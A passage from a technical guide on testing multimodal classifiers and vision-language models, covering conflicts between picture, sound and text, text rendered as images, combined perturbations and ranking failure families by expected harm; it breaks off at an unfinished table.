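| Model | Picture alone | Picture and agreeing text | Contradicting text: picture's answer | Contradicting text: text's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
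| Qwen3-VL-8B | 85.40% | 94.50% | 47.25% | 42.20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.35% | 94.45% | 32.70% | 55.25% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 86.80% | 95.85% | 33.45% | 54.55% |
| InternVL3-8B | 82.50% | 93.95% | 30.10% | 56.75% |

The prompt in this experiment didn't specify which source to trust, so the last two columns show preferences rather than errors. When Pan and colleagues told Qwen3-VL-8B to answer from the image, it gave the image's answer 61.10% of the time and wrongly gave the text's answer 28.45%.

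Whether a model favours the image or the text also depends on the test, so one dataset is not enough to call it "text-biased" or "image-biased". When shown simple coloured shapes with a caption naming another colour, and not told which to trust, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the picture's answer in 93% of cases and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in only 7%. On riddle-like descriptions with misleading pictures, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the picture's answer in 20%.

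Image noise can also have a larger effect when the text contradicts the picture. Heavy blur lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 85.40% to 65.10% when it had only the picture. When the picture came with a contradicting text, the same blur lowered the share of answers that matched the picture from 47.25% to 3.20%. A blur test with matching captions would not reveal this effect, because the caption helps the model where the picture is unclear.

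### Sound that doesn't belong to the picture

The MMA-Bench dataset in *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (Chen, Chakka and colleagues, 2025) has 658 short video clips in which the source of the sound is visible. Each clip also has a copy with the sound of another event, such as video of a church bell with the sound of a dog barking. For each clip, a model answers one question about what is shown and one about what is heard. The table gives accuracy with matched and swapped sound.

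| Model | Picture question | Sound question |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.9% → 95.3% | 60.4% → 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 94.9% → 94.1% | 59.2% → 4.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 92.9% → 83.7% | 57.4% → 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 76.7% → 58.7% | 46.6% → 25.2% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 56.4% → 36.1% | 36.1% → 18.5% |
| PandaGPT | 28.8% → 29.8% | 13.1% → 1.2% |

Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and VideoLLaMA2 lost 18 to 21 points of accuracy on both questions, so each input interfered with the other. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and PandaGPT kept their accuracy on the picture question but fell to 1–4% on the sound question. If the test had included only the picture question, these two would have appeared the most robust, even though they hardly use the sound.

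Results with the sound replaced by silence support this reading for the matched clips too. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B answered 54.4% of the sound questions correctly with silence and 46.6% with the real sound. (The paper's text gives 46.6% for both, but on either figure the sound didn't help.) The model's score on matched clips is weak evidence of how well it recognizes sounds, because it can guess the sound from the picture.

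Chen and colleagues leave mistimed sound to future work. The expected answer for mistimed sound also depends on the task. If a bell is heard half a second after it is seen ringing, an event classifier should keep its label, but a tool that looks for dubbed or edited video should report the delay.

Billa tested speech against a written transcript. In each of 57,602 items, across eight languages, the transcript differs from the recording in one detail, such as a number or a "not". The prompt warns that the transcript may be wrong and tells the model to answer from what it hears. The measure is the share of answers that follow the text:

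$$\text{TDR} = \frac{\text{answers that follow the text}}{\text{answers that follow the text} + \text{answers that follow the audio}}$$

When the recording and the transcript conflicted, Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the wrong one in 16.6% of cases, GPT-4o in 23.2%, Ultravox in 48.8% and Qwen2-Audio in 63.2%. When Billa replaced the recording with a second transcript, so that both sources were text, the rate fell to 1.6% for Gemini and 0.9% for GPT-4o. Gemini also answered 97.2% of the questions correctly from the audio alone. Neither difficulty processing the audio nor a failure to understand the instruction can explain most of Gemini's errors.

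Gemini followed the text in 8.1% of English items and 31.8% of Chinese ones, so testing only in English would have been misleading for a service that also handles Chinese.

### Remedies and their cost on matched pairs

A fix that makes a model rely less on one input can improve its performance on mismatched pairs but reduce it on matched ones. Since most real pairs match, a small loss on them can outweigh a large gain on the rest.

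Changing the prompt is the simplest remedy, but its effect is hard to predict. Billa compared four prompts for Gemini on English and Japanese items. The TDR was 19.0% when the prompt said the transcript might contain errors, 7.9% when it told the model to ignore the transcript completely, 3.8% when it called the transcript deliberately corrupted, and 33% when it asked the model to transcribe the audio before answering. These results cover only conflicting pairs. If the transcript is usually correct, a prompt that calls it corrupted may make the model discard useful text.

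Zhang and colleagues compared prompting with training. Their dataset, MMMC, contains 20,000 pictures with questions that assume something false about them. GPT-4o-mini wrote the questions by replacing an object, attribute or relationship in a real question, and people checked the results. A correct answer points out the false assumption. The table gives the share of answers that accepted it instead, as judged by GPT-4o models.

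| Model | No remedy | Prompt to check the picture | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 40.6% | 60.0% | 32.8% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 48.0% | 37.4% | 32.0% | 20.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 67.0% | 50.0% | 42.8% | 31.3% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 70.6% | 69.5% | 70.3% | 57.2% |

The prompt helped two of these models, made the smallest one worse and hardly affected InstructBLIP. For GPT-4o, the rate was 57% with or without the prompt. Fine-tuning used example answers, while reinforcement learning rewarded the model when another model judged that its answer agreed with the reference. Reinforcement learning gave the lowest rates, but its results varied more between runs. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the standard deviation over three runs was 5.1 points, compared with 0.7 for fine-tuning.

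Every question in MMMC has a false assumption, so a model that always answered "the image doesn't show that" would do very well. Zhang and colleagues used nine general benchmarks to check whether training had side effects. Qwen2-VL-7B's scores hardly changed on most of them, which suggests that it didn't learn to object to every question. InstructBLIP lost half its score on one benchmark after fine-tuning and three quarters on two others after reinforcement learning. But general benchmarks, some of them multiple-choice, give a model little opportunity to object to a valid question. The original questions, before GPT-4o-mini altered them, would be a better control because their assumptions are true.

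Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on 1,207 matched clips and ten copies of each with the wrong sound, always with the correct answer for the modality in the question. On clips with the wrong sound, accuracy rose from 58.7% to 94.4% for the picture question and from 25.2% to 79.8% for the sound question. On matched clips, it rose from 76.7% to 94.7% and from 46.6% to 88.1%, respectively. Part of the gain probably comes from training on clips and labels like those in the test, which the other models in the comparison didn't have.

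The tuned model did not get better at detecting mismatches. On a separate test of whether the sound and picture match, it scored 49.57% both before and after training. Following the named modality and reporting a conflict are different skills, and the training data have to cover whichever one the tester's rule requires.

The labels of wrongly paired training data matter for the same reason. A classifier trained on disaster posts with random pictures learns to ignore the pictures if each pair keeps the text's label, but learns to compare picture and text if the label is "image and text do not match". The choice of layers to train can matter too. Billa's experiments trained Ultravox on half conflicting and half matched items. Training only the layer that connects the audio to the language model made Ultravox follow the text more, while training the language model made it follow the text less.

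Random pairs alone are poor training data for detecting real misinformation. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments, a classifier trained on random pairs from the same topic scored 96.6% on new pairs of the same kind. The figure was 75.9% when CLIP chose the pairs. On COSMOS, the classifier trained on random pairs scored 51.5%, about the same as guessing. Papadopoulos and colleagues instead propose using CLIP to match real photographs with false captions written by people, and report that adding such pairs raised accuracy on VERITE by 9.2%. In a sample of 100 of these pairs, however, six were accidentally true and nine were unclear.

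Steering changes a model's internal computation while it answers, without any training. Pan and colleagues used ten examples to find the 30 attention heads (units that control which parts of the input the model draws on) that most influence which source the model follows. They then adjusted those heads to favour the trusted source. For Qwen3-VL-8B on MC², this raised the share of answers that matched the picture from 47.25% to 79.50%, compared with 61.10% for the prompt.

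Simply removing the text does better still on these pairs, at 85.40%. For the other three models, steering towards the picture gave 52–61%, while the picture alone gave 82–87%. Removing the text costs accuracy when it agrees with the picture, though. For Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy on such pairs is 94.50% with the text and 85.40% without it. If $q$ is the share of contradictory pairs, keeping both inputs without steering is better as long as

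$$94.50(1-q) + 47.25q > 85.40$$

which holds when $q$ is below about 19%. Real captions would probably give a lower threshold, because Pan and colleagues wrote the agreeing texts to contain the picture's answer.

The adaptive version is meant to provide both benefits by steering more strongly when the model's image-only and text-only predictions differ. When the inputs agree, it keeps most of the advantage of having both. The detection step flagged 83% of contradictory pairs but also 26% of agreeing ones. Both rates come from the 200 examples used to set the threshold, so they may be somewhat worse on new data. The method also requires running the model on each input separately, which adds computation.

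### Running a mismatch test

The tester first chooses one of the three rules and makes sure the classifier can apply it, for example by adding a mismatch label to its output classes.

The next step is adding matched controls, which are genuine pairs from the same source as the mismatched ones. People should check a sample of these controls, because a collection of real posts will already contain some mismatched pairs.

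To create random mismatches, the tester can replace each post's picture with one from a post that has a different label and comes from a different event. Swapping the pictures of two similar posts, such as reports of two broken bridges, is a good way to create hard mismatches.

| | Picture of bridge A | Picture of bridge B |
|---|---|---|
| Text about bridge A | Matched | Mismatched |
| Text about bridge B | Mismatched | Matched |

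Every text and every picture now appears once with each label, so a classifier that reads only one of them gets exactly 50% of the pairs right. An additive classifier can't get all four pairs right either, as the EMAP examples showed. Each text needs a detail that fits only one of the pictures, or the mismatch can't be detected without outside evidence. As with image substitutes, the search for similar posts should use a different encoder from the classifier's. Annotators then look for swapped pairs that happen to fit.

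To create a contradictory pair, the tester keeps the picture and changes one object, attribute or relationship in the text. Each of these three kinds of change should be scored separately, because Zhang and colleagues found that models handled objects best and relationships worst. The tester should also make an edit of the same length that leaves the text true, so that a classifier can't score well by treating every edited text as a contradiction.

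Testing a video classifier requires a copy of each clip with the wrong sound, one with silence and one with black frames. To test timing, the tester can shift the sound by several amounts, including zero.

Researchers should then train text-only and image-only classifiers on the same pairs. If either does clearly better than guessing, the pairs contain a shortcut, and the multimodal score will be too high.

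When the classifier is supposed to report mismatches, the main results are the miss rate and the false alarm rate. The miss rate should be given separately for random, hard and contradictory pairs, since a good result on random pairs can hide a poor result on the others. The false alarm rate needs a large sample of matched pairs, because nearly all traffic is matched. For example, 15 false alarms on 500 matched pairs is a rate of 3%, with a 95% interval of about 1.8% to 4.9%. For a service with 10,000 matched posts a day, that interval means 180 to 490 false alarms a day.

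When the classifier is supposed to follow a named modality, the tester should report how often it gave that modality's answer, the other modality's answer, or neither. Many answers from the other modality show that it is following the wrong source, while many that match neither suggest that the conflict disrupts it or that it can't extract the evidence. Asking the same questions with only the named input shows how much the conflict lowered accuracy.

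## Moving content between text and image

These tests move information from one modality to the other, so the correct label stays the same as long as no information is lost. For example, the sender of the flood post could type "No way across since last night. We are fine." under the photograph, or print the same words across it and leave the caption empty. A relief organisation should file both versions under damage to infrastructure.

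| Move | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Text becomes an image | A screenshot of the caption | The letters become too small to read |
| A word becomes a picture | "No way across the" followed by a small picture of a river | The picture shows one particular river, or looks like a lake |
| A photograph becomes a description | "A road bridge with one span lying in brown water" | The description omits a detail that decides the label |

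The fusion classifier from the dilution study would fail the first test because its image network was trained to recognise objects rather than text, and its text encoder would receive an empty caption. For a classifier like this, the test mainly checks whether an OCR step extracts the words from the image. The problem doesn't show up on datasets such as Hateful Memes, which supply the words of each meme as separate text. Most of the experiments use VLMs because they can read text in images directly.

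### Checking that nothing is lost

For a screenshot, the tester should ask people to transcribe the image after the classifier has resized it, because text that is clear in the original may then be illegible. For example, letters 16 pixels high in an image 800 pixels wide are less than 5 pixels high once an encoder has shrunk the image to a width of 224 pixels.

When a picture replaces a word, annotators can name what they see, both with and without the surrounding sentence. Pictures can't replace some words, such as "since last night" or the "no" in "no bridge".

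No description contains everything in a photograph, so descriptions need a different check, one that tests only whether they keep what the task requires. One group of annotators labels the post with the photograph, and another labels it with the description in its place. If both groups choose the original label about equally often, the description is probably good enough for this task, though perhaps not for another.

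### Text rendered as an image

*Same Content, Different Answers* tests 15 VLMs on REST, a benchmark that presents each question as text, as an image, and as a mixture of the two. Its main measure is the share of questions that get the same answer in all three formats. Each model also transcribes the image, and the main results include only questions whose letters and digits it transcribed perfectly. Even on these questions, agreement ranged from 6.6% for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny to 90.7% for GPT-5-mini.

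Accuracy can hide much of this disagreement. On a new set of simple equation systems, GPT-4o-mini transcribed every image correctly and solved 65.3% of the problems as text, 61.3% in mixed form and 62.0% as images. But it gave the same answer in all three formats only 39.3% of the time. Some of the disagreement is probably unrelated to format. Two wrong answers rarely match without answer options, and a model that often gets a problem wrong might also change its answer after a paraphrase. A reworded text version would be a useful control.

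*VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares typed questions with questions rendered as images, using 1,500 items. Two thirds of the items also have an ordinary picture, which stays separate from the rendered question.

| Model | Question as text | Question as image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 81.9% | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.5% | 57.8% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 67.2% | 64.1% |
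| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 61.9% | 61.6% |
| NEO-9B-SFT | 59.5% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.1% | 52.3% |

The gap doesn't follow size or general ability. GPT-5.2 lost 11.7 points, while MiMo-VL, with 7 billion parameters, lost almost nothing.

The gap between typed questions and questions rendered as images also depends on font and type size. For GLM-4.1V, it grew to 7.7 points with 9-point type and 9.2 points with a handwriting font, and nearly disappeared with larger type or standard fonts. Clean rendering helped Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B less. Both did best with 32- to 48-point type, but still scored lower than they did with typed questions.

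Studies disagree about how much fonts affect accuracy. In REST's harder version, most models' accuracy differed by less than two points between fonts, including a cursive one. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, found that the font changed accuracy by up to 47 points, with a handwriting font lowering it the most. They suggest that REST found no effect because it measured consistency instead of accuracy, but REST's font comparison also used accuracy. A more likely reason is that REST removes questions the model failed to transcribe, which would hide the harm from a font that mostly causes reading errors.

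Results on real documents can also differ from results on text printed on a white canvas. Sun and colleagues tested models on questions about scientific papers, using either the text or images of the PDF pages. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 53.3% correctly with the text and 70.8% with the page images. They suggest this is because the models' training data included many such pages. But they used only the relevant pages, and a page also has a layout, so the two versions may not have contained exactly the same information.

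### Separating reading errors from reasoning errors

A model may fail on a screenshot because it misreads the words, or because it reads them correctly and then uses them badly. Three runs help separate these causes. The model first receives the original text, then the rendered image, and then its own transcript of that image, pasted into a fresh prompt as text. With $A$ for accuracy,

$$A_{\text{text}} - A_{\text{image}} = (A_{\text{text}} - A_{\text{transcript}}) + (A_{\text{transcript}} - A_{\text{image}})$$

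The first bracket is the loss from faulty transcription. The second is the loss that remains when the transcription is the same but the model must answer from the picture. Sun and colleagues did all three runs with seven VLMs. The table gives Qwen3-VL-8B's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 78.44% | 93.56% |
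| Own transcript | 73.61% | 94.77% |
| Image | 71.01% | 30.71% |
| Total gap, in points | 7.43 | 62.85 |
| Due to reading | 4.83 | −1.21 |
| Remainder | 2.60 | 64.06 |

Faulty transcription accounted for 65% of the gap on MMLU. On GSM8K, the model did slightly better with the transcripts than with the original text, so it could evidently read the problems, and the whole loss had another cause.

Sun and colleagues think the model stops working through problems when they are given as images. Qwen3-VL-8B's answers averaged 618 characters with text and 32 with images. When the researchers sorted 4,195 errors from all the models by type, calculation mistakes made up 11.1% with text and 16.7% with images, while the shares due to missing knowledge and faulty logic hardly changed.

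To fix this, they trained the model on its own correct solutions to typed problems, each paired with an image of the problem. They trained only a small set of added weights in the language model and left the image encoder unchanged. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on GSM8K images rose from 30.71% to 92.72%, and its accuracy with text rose slightly. Its accuracy on MMLU images, which were not in the training data, rose by 1.7 points.

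The explanation is plausible for arithmetic but probably incomplete. Training only the image encoder on the same solutions raised accuracy to 85.29%, so changing the visual features can also close most of the gap. REST told the models to reason step by step in every format, but Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite still solved 79.4% of one set of mathematics problems when they were presented as text and only 50.5% when they were presented as images.

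The split has limits, because the remainder includes reading errors that occur only when the model isn't asked to transcribe, as well as any effect of the prompts or the answer-extraction program. Qwen2.5-VL-32B solved 94.92% of the GSM8K problems when the instruction was printed in the image with the problem, but 4.47% when the instruction was typed. Pixtral-12B solved 3.79% from the original text and 55.12% from its own transcript. A transcript can't contain more of the problem than the original, so these results most likely reflect the prompt or the answer format. The tester should use the same instruction and extraction rule in all three runs, and read some raw answers before computing anything.

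The transcript also has to come from the model under test. Liu and colleagues used separate OCR programs instead. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 59.1% with typed questions, 56.0% with text from PaddleOCR-VL, 52.3% with images, and 33.2% with text from Tesseract, an older program. A good OCR step would therefore help this model and a bad one would hurt it, but these scores don't measure the model's own reading errors. The model received text in both the typed and PaddleOCR-VL runs, so the 3.1-point gap between them must come from OCR mistakes, lost layout or chance, though Liu and colleagues take it as a sign that models treat typed text and pixels differently.

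### Pictures in place of words

*TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaces words in MMLU questions with pictures of the things they name, such as playing cards or a petrol tank. The benchmark has 1,516 questions with an average of 4.6 pictures each. All 42 models scored lower with the pictures, by an average of 19.6 points. The drop ranged from 4.2 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 47.4 for InternVL2-8B. Models trained to reason before answering lost an average of 10.1 points, compared with 25.5 for the others.

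The benchmark automates the checks described above. Gemini 2.0 Flash first judged whether each picture could stand for its word in the sentence. It then had to answer the question correctly from the original text, incorrectly with the words deleted, and correctly with a caption in place of each picture. The second condition ensures that the answer depends on the deleted words, and the third shows that a model can recover enough from the pictures to answer.

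Two annotators, choosing among four options, identified the intended word for 92.0% and 89.2% of 213 pictures, an average error rate of 9.4%. If errors are independent, a question with 4.6 pictures has a 36% chance of containing at least one that would be misidentified. Many of these mistakes wouldn't change the answer, and the errors may cluster in a few questions. But the smallest gaps, of around 4 points, could come from unclear pictures as easily as from the models.

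The filters also affect the size of the gap. When the researchers repeated the last two checks with GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash's gap rose from 4.2 to 7.7 points, although the ranking of nine models stayed the same. The average gap also overstates the effect of replacing a few words at random, because the filters keep only questions that depend on the replaced words.

Adding blank white images to the original text changed accuracy by at most one point, so the extra length of the input doesn't explain the loss. Replacing each word with an image of the printed word lowered accuracy much less than replacing it with a picture of the thing, so most of the loss comes from difficulty recognising what the picture is meant to convey. Accuracy was 4.6 points lower with photographs found by a search than with generated pictures, probably because the photographs contain distracting details.

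Training on such mixed inputs narrows the gap. Qwen2-VL-7B had a gap of 16.7 points after training on about 117,000 examples with pictures in place of words, compared with 26.8 points after training on the same examples as plain text. Hua and colleagues report no noticeable drop in performance on ordinary tests of images and text.

In classification, the closest everyday case to moving content between text and image is a post that uses an emoji instead of a word. But the classifier usually receives the emoji as a text character, so the swap tests the text encoder unless the post is a screenshot.

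### Evidence that contradicts what the model knows

Moving a passage into an image can also change whether a model's answer agrees with it. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) tested 13 models with passages that contradict their learned answers. They asked each model every question five times without a passage and kept only the questions it answered the same way each time. They then supplied a passage supporting a different answer, either as text or as an image of that text, and counted how often the model gave the passage's answer in all three responses.

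On each of the two datasets, ConflictQA and NQ-Swap, nine of the 13 models followed the passage more often when it was an image than when it was text. The difference was usually small, with a median of 2.7 points on ConflictQA and 4.6 on NQ-Swap, but for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 32.0 and 20.1 points. GPT-4o followed the image version more often on ConflictQA and the text version more often on NQ-Swap. Both LLaVA models followed the text version more often on both datasets.

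In a second test, the model received two passages with competing answers, one as text and one as an image. The table shows the results on ConflictQA as the share of answers that followed the image minus the share that followed the text, in percentage points.

| Model | One passage | Two passages, image first | Two passages, text first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +32.0 | +33.8 | +27.6 |
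| GPT-5.4 | +10.8 | +0.8 | +26.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +7.0 | −59.3 | +63.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | −2.4 | −87.0 | +51.9 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −9.0 | −70.8 | −76.6 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B mostly followed whichever passage came second, so a tester who always put the image first would conclude that they favor text. For many models, the preferences were also much weaker on NQ-Swap, at only 2.1 and 4.3 points for Claude. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because the two passages in NQ-Swap differ only in the name that answers the question, while those in ConflictQA are written separately.

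A model may prefer text only because it has trouble reading passages shown as images. Lee and colleagues found some evidence for this when they gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B images cut into small tiles, as LLaVA receives them. Qwen's mild preference for images on NQ-Swap became a preference for text about as strong as LLaVA's. Giving LLaVA images resized for Qwen changed its preference only slightly, so how the images are prepared isn't the whole cause.

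A prompt to consider both sources didn't reliably help, and it made GPT-5.4 favour the image far more when the image came first. Fine-tuning worked somewhat better. It lowered the rate at which Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed a single misleading image from 92.9% to 83.3%, and raised the rate for reliable images from 80.4% to 83.9%.

These results suggest testing a misinformation detector on the same false claim as typed text and as a screenshot. If the model has learned that the claim is false, a screenshot may be more likely than typed text to override that knowledge.

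### Words within photographs

Photographs often contain words on signs, packets and clothing. In a well-known demonstration from 2021, CLIP classified an apple as an iPod because someone had stuck a note with "iPod" handwritten on it to the fruit. The correct label was still "apple", since the note didn't change the object.

*SCAM* (Westerhoff and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of real photographs in which a handwritten note beside an object names something else. The notes considerably reduced the accuracy of CLIP-type models and VLMs, although VLMs with larger language models were less affected. Words added with an image editor had much the same effect as handwritten ones, so testers can create such examples without taking new photographs.

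A classifier that names objects should ignore a written note in the photograph, but one that sorts disaster posts should use a sign saying "Bridge closed". A good test therefore includes both misleading and informative words, along with a copy of each photograph in which the note is blank, to separate the effect of the word from the effect of covering part of the picture.

### From question answering to classification

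Most of these numbers come from questions with long answers or several reasoning steps, so the loss is probably smaller for a simple classifier. A VLM that outputs only a label writes no reasoning in either format, so shortened reasoning can't cause a gap, though reading errors still can.

The effect also depends on the task. On *VISTA-Bench*, moving the question into an image lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score by 2.0 points for questions about what a picture shows, and by 10.7 points for questions that also need expert knowledge. Classifying disaster posts resembles the first kind of task, while judging whether a claim is true is closer to the second.

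These benchmarks often render the whole question as an image, including the answer options. In a classification test, the tester should move only the words of the post into the image and keep the instructions and label list as typed text. The result should be compared with a control that keeps the caption typed and has an empty bar across the photograph, the same size as the one holding the printed words. Otherwise, a drop in score could mean only that the printed words hid the broken span.

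The tester can start with one clean rendering that uses large, dark letters in a standard font on a plain background. The tester should then change font, size and layout one at a time. If a small handwritten font lowers accuracy, for example, the cause could be either the size or the handwriting. Layouts might include text in a bar above the photograph, text printed across the photograph, and text in a separate screenshot. If real posts come mostly from two or three apps, reproducing those apps' screenshot styles matters more than covering a wide range of fonts.

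Finally, the tester runs the model on the typed caption, the image and the model's own transcript for each post, and compares the three predictions. If the model labels a post correctly from the typed caption but wrongly from both the image and the transcript, the likely cause is a reading error, which larger type or a better OCR step may fix. If only the image leads to a wrong label, the first remedy to try is giving the model its own transcript as text.

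## Combining the tests and ranking the families

Most of the tests so far damage or change one modality at a time, but a real post can have both a blurred photograph and a mistyped caption. Either fault alone may do little harm because the classifier can rely on the intact modality. With both faults, neither modality may be reliable, so a classifier can pass every separate test and still fail badly on such posts.

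### Interaction between two kinds of damage

Let $d_I$ be the drop in accuracy when only the image is damaged, $d_T$ the drop when only the text is damaged, and $d_{IT}$ the drop when both are. The interaction is

$$\gamma = d_{IT} - (d_I + d_T)$$

A positive $\gamma$ means that damaging both modalities together lowers performance by more than the sum of the two separate drops. This differs from the cross-modal interaction that EMAP measures, because even an additive classifier can have a positive $\gamma$. For example, if a post's score is 1 point above the threshold and each kind of damage lowers it by 0.6, only the two together change the label.

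Each post contributes to $\gamma$ separately. The table shows three patterns for a post that the classifier labels correctly when nothing is damaged.

| Image damaged | Text damaged | Both damaged | Contribution to $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Wrong | +1 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −1 |

In the first row, either modality alone is enough, so separate tests miss the failure. In the last row, the classifier needs both, so adding the separate drops counts the same lost post twice. These two patterns can cancel in $\gamma$. If 40 posts in 1,000 follow the first pattern and 40 follow the last, $\gamma$ is zero even though the separate tests missed 40 errors, so it is worth counting the posts in the first row as well as reporting $\gamma$.

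### A malware classifier with four inputs

*Malformer* (Howard, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) gives a striking example of interaction. Its classifier labels Windows programs as malicious or harmless, using four inputs derived from the same file. The file's bytes become the colours of an image and the samples of a sound clip, while a disassembler extracts the code as text and a graph of function calls. The classifier was 98.3% accurate on 20,154 test files. The table shows the drops in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing pairs of inputs.

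| Inputs removed | Separate drops | Joint drop | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and graph | 0.4 + 3.3 | 19.4 | 15.7 |
| Image and text | 0.4 + 1.9 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Graph and audio | 3.3 + 4.1 | 9.9 | 2.5 |
| Image and audio | 0.4 + 4.1 | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Text and audio | 1.9 + 4.1 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| Graph and text | 3.3 + 1.9 | 5.2 | 0.0 |

Judging by the separate drops, the image is the least important input, yet it belongs to both of the worst pairs.

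Part of the loss may come from how Howard and colleagues removed the inputs. They replaced the image encoder's output with zeros and the text with an empty string, which can push all the scores in one direction. Without image and text, accuracy was 82.4% and F1 was 0.850. On a test set with equal numbers of malicious and harmless files, these figures imply that the classifier still caught nearly every malicious file but flagged about 35% of the harmless ones. A different threshold might recover some of the loss.

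The worst pairs also don't arise naturally. Making the image and the sound clip requires only the file's bytes and never failed, but disassembly often did. Accuracy was 99.6% when only the text was missing for this reason and 99.3% when only the graph was, compared with 97.8% when all four inputs were present. The failure itself probably helps the classifier, because in the full dataset about 96% of the files with a graph but no text are malicious, and about 82% of those with text but no graph are harmless.

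A caption and a photograph usually overlap much less than four versions of one file, so interactions this large may be uncommon for posts. But the example shows that small drops from perturbing each input separately don't rule out large interactions.

### Damaging every combination of text, audio and video

*Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026) tests a classifier that judges a speaker's sentiment from words, voice and face. Kong, Yao and colleagues removed one continuous stretch from each modality in turn, from each pair, and from all three. Using stretches of 20%, 40% and 60% gave 21 conditions.

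Macro-F1 was 0.655 on intact clips and 0.634 on a mixture of the seven combinations at 40%. It fell to 0.454 without any text and to 0.148 with all three modalities removed, the same score as always answering "negative". For the 21 conditions, Kong and colleagues publish only improvements over a simpler model, not the scores, so $\gamma$ can't be calculated.

Text was the main influence on the predicted class for 681 of 728 validation clips. A classifier that relies this heavily on text gets little help from its other inputs when the text is unreliable, so testing changes to the text alone probably finds most of its failures.

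A joint test should damage the raw inputs rather than features extracted from them. Kong and colleagues removed the text features after BERT had processed the whole sentence, so the remaining vectors could still contain information about the missing words. When they deleted the words before running BERT, macro-F1 on the damaged validation clips fell from 0.639 to 0.607.

### Benchmarks that damage image and text together

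An early test, *Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2023), found that damaging both modalities can lower robustness more than damaging one. Two benchmarks from 2026 allow a stricter test, which compares the drop from damaging both modalities with the sum of the drops from damaging each alone, but their results conflict.

The first, *SnapBench* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026), tests retrieval rather than classification. It gave 16 models a photograph and a short question, such as "What kind of plant is this?", and measured how often the first search result was right. Across six pairings of image and text damage, the drops from damaging each input alone added up to 6.0 points on average, and damaging both together caused a drop of 13.6 points, an interaction of +7.6. The interaction was positive for 11 of the 16 models.

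The values behind the average range from −15.8 to +36.5 points. Two models from one family, GME-2B and GME-7B, account for more than half of the total, and without them the average is 3.5. Some individual results are hard to believe. Compressing the photograph and inserting stray characters in the question lowered GME-7B's score by 48.5 points when done together, though the drops from doing each separately add up to only 0.9. The same combination raised VLM2Vec-Full's score by 12.4 points. A difference in how the joint runs were prepared could explain such results, and a joint run with the damage set to zero could show whether there was one.

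Chen and colleagues also looked for a positive interaction in 47 real queries with both kinds of fault and found one of +6.2 points. This supports the direction of the result, but 47 queries are too few to estimate its size reliably.

The second benchmark gave the opposite result on average. *Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) damaged the text, pictures and sound of 273 multiple-choice questions. In four models tested on joint damage, the average joint drop was 0.9 to 22.6 points smaller than the sum of the separate drops, depending on the model and the modalities.

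There were exceptions. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus lost 1.4 points when 30% of the words were missing, 3.3 with heavy image noise, and 10.6 with both, an interaction of +5.9. Gemini 3 Flash lost 9.0, 13.2 and 10.8 points under the same conditions, so removing words from questions with noisy images seemed to help. This is probably at least partly chance, given the small sample. Kang and colleagues also excluded damaged images and sounds that annotators couldn't interpret, so different conditions don't always cover the same questions.

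Neither benchmark supports a general rule for predicting the drop when both modalities are perturbed from the drops when each is perturbed alone. The tester has to measure the joint drop for the classifier in use, preferably also with the image and text perturbed at different strengths. With heavy image noise, all 14 models that Kang and colleagues evaluated did worse with mildly damaged text than with heavily damaged text.

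A grid is convenient for covering unequal strengths. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) combines six levels of blur with six levels of word replacement, for 36 conditions per example. A word replaced at one level keeps the same replacement at every higher level, so changes between levels don't come from a new random choice of words. Three levels of each, including zero, would be enough for a first test.

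### Estimating the worst case

Random perturbations show how a classifier responds to accidental damage. To estimate the worst case, a tester can search for a pair of small changes, one to the image and one to the text, that together lower the correct label's score as much as possible. The tester sets limits beforehand on the size of each change and the number of attempts. Searching for both changes together matters because the most damaging change to the text may depend on how the image has changed.

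The result is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, since a better search might find a more harmful pair. *Understanding and Measuring Robustness of Multimodal Learning* (Vishwamitra, Hu and colleagues, 2021) directed such a search at the link between the modalities and found that the fusion step was vulnerable in every model tested. The finding is a reason to test current classifiers, but it isn't evidence about them because the tested models are old.

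Success rates from a search don't belong in a ranking based on ordinary traffic. The drops of about 23% in *Robustness of Fusion-based Multimodal Classifiers to Cross-Modal Content Dilutions*, for example, probably overstate the harm from ordinary added text.

### Ranking families by expected harm

Weighting by frequency, used earlier for noise levels, also works for whole families. In ordinary traffic, a family's expected harm is its share of posts times the error rate it adds. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 posts with at most one change each.

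| Family | Share of posts | Added error, in points | Extra errors | Cost per error | Total cost |
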